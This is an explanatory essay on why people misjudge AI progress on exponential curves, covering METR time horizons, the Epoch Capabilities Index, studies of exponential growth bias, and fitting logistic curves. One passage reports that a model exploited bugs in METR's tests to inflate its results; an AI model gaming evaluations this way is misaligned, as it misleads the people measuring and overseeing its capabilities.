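# Why people misjudge where they stand on an exponential curve of AI capability

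## Exponential growth and what it means to have a position on the curve

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved along fairly steady curves for several years, while opinion about it has swung widely. At times many commentators expect machines that can do most human work to arrive very soon, and at other times they call the industry a bubble. These swings have a lot to do with the shape of the curve. People find it hard to picture growth by multiplication, and because such a curve looks much the same from every point on it, looking around gives them little help in judging where they are.

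### Doubling times and the missing knee

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period of time. Its pace is usually stated as a doubling time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T months reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

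Few things double for ever, and many processes follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, is at half the ceiling. With a ceiling K, an early doubling time T and a starting value close to 1, the curve's height at time t is K / (1 + K × 2^(−t/T)).

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Its logarithm (base 10) | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,024 |
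|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.81 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.41 | 205 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.01 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.61 | 819 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4.21 | 964 |

After six doubling times, the exponential and logistic curves are still only 6% apart. The logistic curve reaches its inflection point after ten. It gains 307 in the two doubling times before that point and the same amount in the two after it, while the exponential keeps doubling.

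An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns from flat to steep, though people often speak of one. If T is the doubling time, then N(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × N(t), so moving s months along the curve multiplies every value by the same number. An observer who waits s months and relabels the vertical axis sees the same picture as before. Whether the present value is 16 or 4,096, half of it was added within the last doubling time and seven eighths within the last three, so the past looks flat. The next doubling time will add as much as all of history so far, so the future looks steep.

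The knee that people see in an exponential curve comes from where the chart's edges are set. On a square chart whose top is the latest value and whose width covers n doublings, the curve reaches 45 degrees log₂(n × ln 2) doublings before the right-hand edge. That is 2.8 doublings for a chart of ten and 3.8 for a chart of twenty. The bend therefore falls just after the seventh doubling on the shorter chart and just after the sixteenth on the longer one, where the seventh is indistinguishable from the baseline. On a logarithmic vertical axis, both curves are straight lines with no bend.

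Strictly speaking, nobody has a position on a pure exponential, because a position has to be measured from something outside the curve. This reference point can be a ceiling, in which case the position is the share of the ceiling already reached, or a landmark that matters for other reasons, such as the first AI that can do a month of a professional's work.

### Two scales for AI capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI on the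 same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. With natural logarithms and b = 1, the odds of success are h/t. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be half an hour. A larger b brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together.

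The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

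METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's newest assessment is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying partly on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold each year.

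The other scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one capability score. The ECI treats a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together from many models' results on many benchmarks. It sets the zero and the size of a point by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable than one with 150.

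In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The latest record is 174, which Epoch AI reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted before Fable 5.2 was released, gave 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the record is at the top of the interval. Re-estimation can also change a score by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November its score was 169.

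### Whether progress is exponential depends on the unit

One of these scales multiplies by ten each year and the other gains 14 points, so one chart looks like a take-off and the other like a steady climb. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, shows that they are nearly the same picture. The ECI behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, since log h occupies the same place in one formula as C does in the other. Lewis also finds that, on METR's own tasks, every additional 6% of the total score goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise takes the logarithm of METR's figures before comparing them with the ECI. At the current rates, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points.

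Hours may not be the natural unit for measuring AI capability. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential comes more from people than from AI, because the time a person needs rises so steeply as a task gets harder for them that a steady gain in AI ability shows up as a multiplying number of hours. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on the same tasks, but few would call them ten times as able.

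Lewis takes seriously the reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can take on jobs twice as long may well be worth about twice as much, in which case hours are the right unit for economic questions. But equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly changed between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

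The ECI has the same problem, because its equal steps follow from the choice of σ. A different curve could fit the benchmark scores equally well and space the models differently. Lewis concludes that no existing scale can measure how much better one model is than another. This is a strong objection to claims about the size of a leap, but a much weaker one to dated forecasts. A forecaster who extends an exponential in hours predicts the same horizon for the same month as one who extends a straight line in log-hours, though the result feels more dramatic in hours.

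Some writers infer linear growth in capability from its inputs. They hold that capability grows with the logarithm of the resources used, chiefly computing power and the money to buy it, and that those resources have grown exponentially. If C = k × log R, where C is capability and R is resources, and R doubles every T months, then C rises by k × log 2 every T months, which is linear growth. If the doubling time of resources tripled, capability would keep rising, but at a third of the pace. Anyone who had expected capability itself to explode would probably mistake the slower growth for a plateau.

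### Four questions and two errors

Arguments about "where AI is on the curve" usually treat four questions as one: how capable systems are now, how fast they are improving, how long the improvement will last, and how much money it is worth. Evidence about one question may be almost no help in answering another.

The current level of AI capability is much less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, which is also why an exponential curve has no real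 knee. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

Larger gaps in level mean longer delays, though still shorter ones than they seem to. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long at 80% success. That gap is five doublings, or a year and a half if both horizons grow equally fast. Naam argues that the horizon for real work grows more slowly, which would be a more serious problem for anyone expecting rapid automation than the gap in level.

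The current level of AI capability and its growth rate don't show how long growth will last. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because small differences in the early part of such a curve imply very different ceilings. Level and rate are even weaker guides to financial returns, which also depend on prices, competition and whether customers can use what the models do. Investors can therefore overpay for a company even if its technology improves as predicted. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful to customers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 on Epoch's own work, and both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

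People who mix up these questions tend to read a pause as the end of progress, or a jump as the arrival of what they had hoped for or dreaded. New models come out at irregular intervals, so even a steady trend includes many pauses and jumps. Between April 16 and October 7, 2025, the best ECI score rose from 147.1 to 150.3, about half the usual pace, and ended two points below Epoch's trend line. Over the next nine weeks it rose to 155.1, about twice the usual pace, and returned to the line. Depending on which period they extrapolated from, people would have expected either stagnation or a take-off.

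Forecasters who ignore every deviation from the trend will miss real changes in pace. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the two reasoning models released in September 2024, scored 136.6. The trend Epoch later fitted to older models predicted 132.7 for that date, with a 90% interval of 127 to 138, so o1-mini could have been an above-average release on the old trend. Three months later, the larger o1 scored 142.7, well above the interval, and the frontier has kept improving at the faster pace since.

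## How people extend a growing curve in their heads

Most people greatly underestimate the later values of an exponentially growing quantity, even when they know its exact growth rate. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias, and since the 1970s they have measured it with questions about savings, food prices, pollution and epidemics. The error is often very large, but it varies a great deal with the wording of the question, which gives some clues about its causes.

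### Two formulas for the error

In the first experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described these answers with a formula. If a quantity really grows by a factor of g^t over t periods, people behave as if it grew by α × g^(β × t). Their answers are exactly right when α and β are both 1. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that α is typically 1 or slightly more and β is below 0.2. With a β of 0.2, ten doublings have the effect of two, so a person who starts from 1 expects 4 instead of 1,024. On this account, people greatly underestimate the growth factor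 but apply it consistently. A longer run of past data didn't help them. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much smaller errors when the series was inverted, so that 1, 2, 4 became 1, ½, ¼, though even then only about a quarter of the people who worked from numbers got the answer right.

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a different formula. Let i be the growth in each period, with 1 standing for 100%, and let a be a person's accuracy. Then

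perceived growth factor = ∏(1 + a × i) + ∑(1 − a) × i

where the product and the sum both run over all the periods. It is as if the person left a share a of each period's interest in the account, where it earns more interest, and put the rest under a mattress. With a = 1 the sum is zero and the answer is correct. With a = 0 the product is 1 and the person sees only linear growth.

If an AI system's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles ten times, it reaches 2^10 = 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Each doubling is growth of 100%, so i = 1. A fully linear reader expects 1 + 10 = 11 hours, or about a day and a half of work. A reader with a = 0.5 expects 1.5^10 + 10 × 0.5, or about 63 hours, which is about a week and a half of work.

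The same errors look different when measured in time. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes three years to grow from one hour to 1,024 hours. The reader with a = 0.5 would expect that growth to take about five years, and the linear reader would expect it to take three centuries.

In this formula the length of a period matters too, because nobody makes an error within a single period. The more finely someone divides the same growth, the more compounding there is to miss:

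| The same three years of growth, stated as | Linear reader (a = 0) | Reader with a = 0.5 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a month, 36 times | 9 hours | 42 hours | 1,024 hours |
| a doubling every 3.6 months, 10 times | 11 hours | 63 hours | 1,024 hours |
| a tenfold increase every year, 3 times | 28 hours | 184 hours | 1,024 hours |

Lenders can therefore gain by quoting interest rates over short periods. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day".

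To measure a, Levy and Tasoff asked 569 American adults about pairs of investments and paid them for accuracy. One question asked what fixed sum would match $100 that grows by 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but someone who assumes linear growth would say $300. The participants had a week, worked at home and could use any tool. Even so, a third of them treated growth as entirely linear, the median a was 0.53, and only 4% were almost exactly right. Age and education made no difference. Some participants also saw a chart under each question that plotted the growth of $100 over whatever period they chose, but this made no difference either.

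About three-quarters of the participants answered correctly when the money grew for only one period. This is evidence against Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, which predicts errors from the first period, and suggests that people struggle with compounding. But Levy and Tasoff told participants the growth rate, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work it out from a series. This may be why the earlier experiments produced larger errors.

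### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether better wording could remove the bias. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when COVID-19 had closed Switzerland's universities and most of its shops, they asked 459 students at Swiss universities questions about an epidemic. None of the students was in a scientific or technical field. They received a flat fee and were asked to answer without a calculator.

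In the scenario, a country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day. At that rate, cases double every three days and reach about a million in 30 days. Measures such as social distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day, so cases would double every eight days and reach about 13,000 in 30 days. Each student saw one of four wordings, which gave either the daily growth rate or the doubling time, and asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million. The students answered for growth with and without the measures, and also estimated how many cases the measures would prevent or how much time they would gain.

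Each cell in the table shows the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit, then the median answer, then the correct answer in brackets.

| Growth stated as | Answer asked for | Fast growth | Slow growth | Benefit of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases | 90%; 15,000 (999,253) | 65%; 5,000 (12,923) | 94%; 8,600 (986,330) |
| Doubling time | Cases | 67%; 256,000 (997,376) | 41%; 15,000 (13,105) | 87%; 82,000 (984,271) |
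| Daily rate | Days | 42%; 30 (30) | 54%; 90 (80) | 44%; 60 (50) |
| Doubling time | Days | 21%; 30 (30) | 28%; 80 (80) | 36%; 50 (50) |

The median forecast for fast growth was too low by a factor of 67 when people were given a daily rate, and by a factor of four when they were given a doubling time. Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts some improvement, since ten doublings involve fewer steps than 30 days of growth, but far less than this. The median answers correspond to an a of about 0.31 for the daily rate and 0.74 for the doubling time, so a person's a is not a fixed trait. Many people can roughly double a number ten times in their heads, but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the 30th power.

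Asking students for a time instead of a number of cases helped even more. Part of the improvement comes from the change of units. For an epidemic growing by 26% a day, an answer that is wrong by a factor of 67 in cases is wrong by 18 days in time. But the change of units can't explain why fewer students underestimated the growth. Students who underestimate it should give too few cases when asked for cases and too many days when asked for a time. Among those given a doubling time, 67% gave too few cases, but only 21% gave too many days.

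Schonger and Sele count an answer as biased only if it underestimates growth, so the 21% leaves out students who expected the epidemic to reach a million cases sooner than it would. When growth was slow and given as a doubling time, the median student overestimated, expecting 15,000 cases when the correct answer was about 13,000.

The students did worst on the benefit of slowing the epidemic. In a follow-up, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, returned to the two groups that had forecast cases and compared each student's estimate of the cases prevented with the difference between that student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. If the students had been consistent, a line fitted through these pairs would have a slope of 1. Among those who saw the question about the measures first, the slope was 0.37 with daily rates and 0.14 with doubling times. They underestimated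 the effect of a change in the growth rate by much more than their own forecasts implied.

METR's doubling time for AI time horizons is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Over three years, a one-hour horizon grows to 48 hours at the first rate and about 5,000 hours at the second. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the same period. Anyone who hears that progress is "about twice as fast" and expects a horizon about twice as long will underestimate it by a factor of about 50.

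Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Among those who forecast cases, 83% of the group with daily rates and 91% of the group with doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which persists even when people know about it. People are also poor judges of when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had hardly any relation to how much it would have improved their answers. Schonger and Sele recommend converting growth rates to doubling times. Dividing 72 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time, so 9% a day is a doubling every eight days. METR and others already publish doubling times for AI, and thinking in them is an easy habit to adopt.

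### When people have to find the rate themselves

People who follow AI have to judge how fast it is improving from a series of results, because new models don't come with a growth rate. Several experiments come closer to that situation.

For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar recruited participants from 43 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw three weekly counts of COVID-19 cases from a real but unnamed country and predicted the counts for the next two weeks. The counts came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, some from early in the outbreak and some from later. Participants earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

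| Period and week forecast | Average actual count | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early outbreak, week 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early outbreak, week 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later outbreak, week 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later outbreak, week 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

Banerjee and colleagues found that the median forecasts curved upward, but far less than the epidemic did, and were closer to a straight line than to the true exponential. Participants who saw the counts as plain numbers did better than those who saw a graph. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the format caused the difference.

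Living through fast growth didn't obviously teach people to recognise it. Participants from countries with at least 1,000 cases made forecasts closer to a straight line than participants from countries with fewer than 100. These were different people in different countries, so the comparison can't show that experience made anyone worse, but it gives some reason to doubt that a few years of rapid AI progress alone will correct the bias.

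The bias also affects how people see the past. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would overrate the models of two years ago and underrate the current ones, even before making any forecast.

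A logarithmic axis can help people extend an exponential curve more accurately. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each judged 20 charts. They underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear axis and the epidemic it showed was already well advanced. Logarithmic axes brought their forecasts closer to the target. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found a similar pattern among 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponentials, perhaps because they mistook the exponentials for quadratic curves. A logarithmic axis and some knowledge of mathematics both reduced the error.

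All of these experiments used a single curve with a steady or nearly steady rate. Real trends sometimes speed up, as AI progress did after the first reasoning models. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (Ostinelli and Luna, 2024) studies how people revise a forecast when an unexpected event changes the pace of a trend, such as a jump in emissions that makes the climate warm faster. The error it describes, acceleration neglect, is consistent with the Swiss students' trouble with a change in the growth rate.

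### Why it can be sensible to expect less

A forecast below the trend can be reasonable. People tend to forecast that a trend will flatten sooner than the data imply, which psychologists call trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013) argue in *Trend Damping* that people have good reason to do this. Populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies usually follow S-curves, because growth eventually runs short of something it needs. Statisticians have also found that damping improves forecasts. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a forecasting method on 1,001 real series, and the version that assumed a fading trend did better over longer periods. A later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed their result.

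Harvey and Reimers ran three online experiments to find out why people damp trends. Participants saw a chart of 50 past values, such as a company's sales, and marked where they expected the next eight. They fell short of steep trends but went too far with shallow ones and with curves that were already levelling off. Harvey and Reimers call this second error "anti-damping". Random noise in the data made both errors larger. An older explanation, that people start from the last value and don't move far enough from it, can't account for anti-damping on its own, because people would then fall short of every rising trend. People also forecast lower values for the same curve when the other charts they saw were mostly flatter.

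In the third experiment each person saw only one chart, so other charts could not have influenced the answer. The 965 people whose answers Harvey and Reimers kept again forecast too low for straight and accelerating trends, and slightly too high for slowing ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that experience gives people a sense of how fast things normally grow, and that people pull each forecast towards it. They cite a 1983 study in which Keren asked Canadians and Israelis to forecast food prices. The Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated the rise by much less.

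This account explains why sensible people might expect a steep AI trend to flatten, since little else in their lives has grown tenfold in a year. It doesn't explain the size of the errors in the epidemic experiments. Harvey and Reimers's accelerating curves were much gentler than exponentials, and people had to extend them by only eight steps. More importantly, someone who expects an epidemic to level off should expect it equally whether the same growth is described as 26% a day or as doubling every three days. Schonger and Sele's students gave a median forecast of 15,000 for the first description and 256,000 for the second. Expecting growth to slow can't produce that seventeenfold difference, so much of the error must come from the calculation.

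### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments used AI progress, and some features of AI data would make the bias stronger or weaker. The data are noisy, and Harvey and Reimers found that noise increases damping. The choice of scale, however, can reduce the error. A person who thinks in straight lines will badly misjudge METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours, but do quite well with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Exponential growth bias should therefore mislead people most about quantities that multiply, such as time horizons, computing power and spending.

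It is also hard to tell from a low forecast alone whether someone has made this error. The reader with a = 0.5 expected a horizon of 63 hours after three years. Someone who understood the mathematics would give the same answer if they thought growth would stop after six doublings, or about 21 months. The linear reader's 11 hours corresponds to growth that stops after about a year. One would have to ask whether the person expects the trend to continue for all three years. If they do and still forecast 63 hours, they have made an arithmetic mistake. Expecting the trend to stop sooner is a claim about AI, which may be right or wrong.

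The bias pushes most people towards expecting too little, which fits the many forecasts of AI progress that proved too slow but does not explain hype well. In Banerjee and colleagues' early-outbreak questions, however, a few participants guessed so high that the average forecast exceeded the real count, although the median was far below it. A few very bold forecasters could dominate a public debate in the same way. Anti-damping might also lead people to expect too much of a technology whose progress is already slowing. Another possible source of overestimates is the popular belief that exponential growth is always very fast. Schonger and Sele worry that this belief makes people overlook exponential growth in its slow early stages, but it could equally lead someone who hears "exponential" to expect an explosion within months.

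These effects are small or confined to a minority, and they don't explain the timing of the swings in opinion about AI. A steady tendency to underestimate growth would keep expectations too low every year, but it would not make the same people switch from expecting general AI within months to expecting a collapse a season later, while the measured trend hardly changes.

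## Why the end of exponential growth cannot be seen in advance

Someone who calculates doubling correctly can still be badly wrong about AI, because future capability also depends on how long the doubling lasts. It can't last forever, so many people look at the latest results for signs that growth is slowing. But a curve approaching a ceiling is almost identical to an exponential for most of its rise, and measurements of AI capability are too rough for anyone to tell the two apart.

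### How far a logistic curve falls short

Let y be a quantity that follows a logistic curve with a ceiling L, and let x be the value it would have had if its early exponential growth had simply continued. Then

1/y = 1/x + 1/L

Multiplying by y and rearranging gives

1 − y/x = y/L

A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential, and the percentage by which it falls short equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind.

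| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall in doublings | Time behind the exponential, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2 days |
| 10% | 0.15 | 17 days |
| 25% | 0.42 | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 75% | 2.00 | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 3.32 | 12 months |

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is a tenth slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 3.6 months has lengthened only to four.

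These shortfalls are small next to the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings. A model at the inflection point would be only one doubling below the exponential. Even at 90% of the ceiling, the shortfall would be less than the width of that interval.

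Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. The test had also nearly run out of tasks that were too hard for Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

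Measurements of many models give a more certain trend than any single measurement, but only if their errors are independent. ErnestScribbler points to an error that the measurements may share. If METR's strongest testers took on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the newest models' horizons. The curve would then bend even if AI capability were still growing exponentially.

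The same equation shows why early data are a poor guide to the ceiling. Since L equals y divided by the shortfall, a model with a 12-hour horizon implies a ceiling of 60 hours if it is 20% below the exponential, 240 hours if it is 5% below, and 1,200 hours if it is 1% below. These ceilings range from a week and a half of work to about seven months, but the readings that would distinguish them differ by less than a third of a doubling.

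### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists know much more about what drives an epidemic than anyone knows about what drives AI capability, and they still can't say precisely when one will turn. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain with a model in which healthy people enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p. The virus spreads at a rate β, and infected people recover or die at a rate m. While infections are still rare in the population, the number of active cases grows at the following daily rates:

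before confinement: β − m
after confinement has taken full effect: β × p/(p + q) − m

If the second rate is negative, the epidemic peaks and shrinks. If it is positive, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend alone doesn't show that the epidemic is under control.

Castro and colleagues' typical estimates for Spain were β = 0.425, m = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007. With these values, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about a month, but cases keep rising. If p had been 0.003, meaning that 0.3% of confined people returned to circulation each day instead of 0.7%, cases would eventually have fallen.

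The model, fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, gave a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown would produce a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and the stricter rules may have turned a slowdown into a decline, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated a complete, error-free series from known values and fitted the model to its growing phase. The possible futures still ranged widely, and included a 3% chance that the epidemic would come under control, even though the true values ruled this out. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Forecasts were reliable only in the short term. Even after the peak in Spain, real cases departed from the most likely path within about two weeks.

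Researchers can usually identify a turning point afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* finds that its method could have detected the three turning points of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak five to ten days after they happened. One day after the last turning point, the method estimated that the second wave would end with between 200 and 247 cases. The estimate later settled at about 249, just outside that range.

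Some outbreaks cannot be predicted even by someone who knows every rate exactly, because whom each patient infects depends on chance. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates that, for a simple outbreak that is bound to die out, the typical spread of final sizes exceeds the average size when patients stop being infectious at less than about 2.4 times the rate at which they infect others.

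AI progress has no equivalent of lockdowns, but a slowdown could likewise mean either that growth is nearing a ceiling or that it is continuing exponentially at a lower rate. If the time horizon went from doubling every 89 days to doubling every 196 days, a chart would show a clear bend, and someone expecting a ceiling would think it had arrived. Yet the horizon would still grow by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

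### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

The best-known attempt to find a bend in AI progress comes from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

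where h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the standard S-shaped function. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

METR had reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. In the version that Ge and colleagues dispute, the line accounts for 98% of the variation in log h (R² = 0.98).

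The disagreement depends largely on how each side measures error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for two models, one at 1 minute and the other, GPT-5, at 137 minutes. The squared errors are 1 and 18,769, so the first model has almost no effect on the fit. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. In logarithms, both predictions are wrong by one doubling and count equally, so the curve has to match the growth of all seven years.

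The last few models cover too little growth to show whether it is linear or exponential. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for three of them: 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. A straight line and an exponential curve drawn from o3 to GPT-5 differ by less than two minutes at Grok 4's release date, while Grok 4's measured horizon is about 15 minutes below both.

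METR's high R² doesn't rule out a logistic curve either. If 15 models were spread evenly over twelve doublings and followed a logistic curve perfectly, with the newest exactly at the inflection point, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their time horizons would still have an R² of 0.997. The bend in the curve would lower R² by only 0.003, while the scatter in METR's real data lowers it by 0.02.

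There is still a good reason to fit the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon in minutes. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a 20% error is seconds for an old model and hours for a new one. Minimising squared error in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. But a logarithmic fit gives a model from 2019 as much influence as the newest one, which is not ideal for detecting a recent change in growth.

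Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the units are squared minutes, as the size of the horizons implies, typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its exponential to minimise this error. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

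### Growth from several S-curves

Their second argument is about causes. They suggest that steady growth in AI capability may come from several technologies that each follow an S-curve, with a new one taking off as an old one flattens. They divide capability into the base model and reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both "base" and "reasoning" are logistic curves over time, and "reasoning" is zero for models without that ability. The two are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. In the fitted version, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

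Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simpler case, in which k S-curves multiply together and reach their inflection points at equal intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. Each time another curve flattens, the growth rate falls by roughly the rate of one curve. With three S-curves, the product grows at three times the rate of a single curve, then at twice that rate, then at the same rate, and then stops growing. After the last inflection point, the product stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling.

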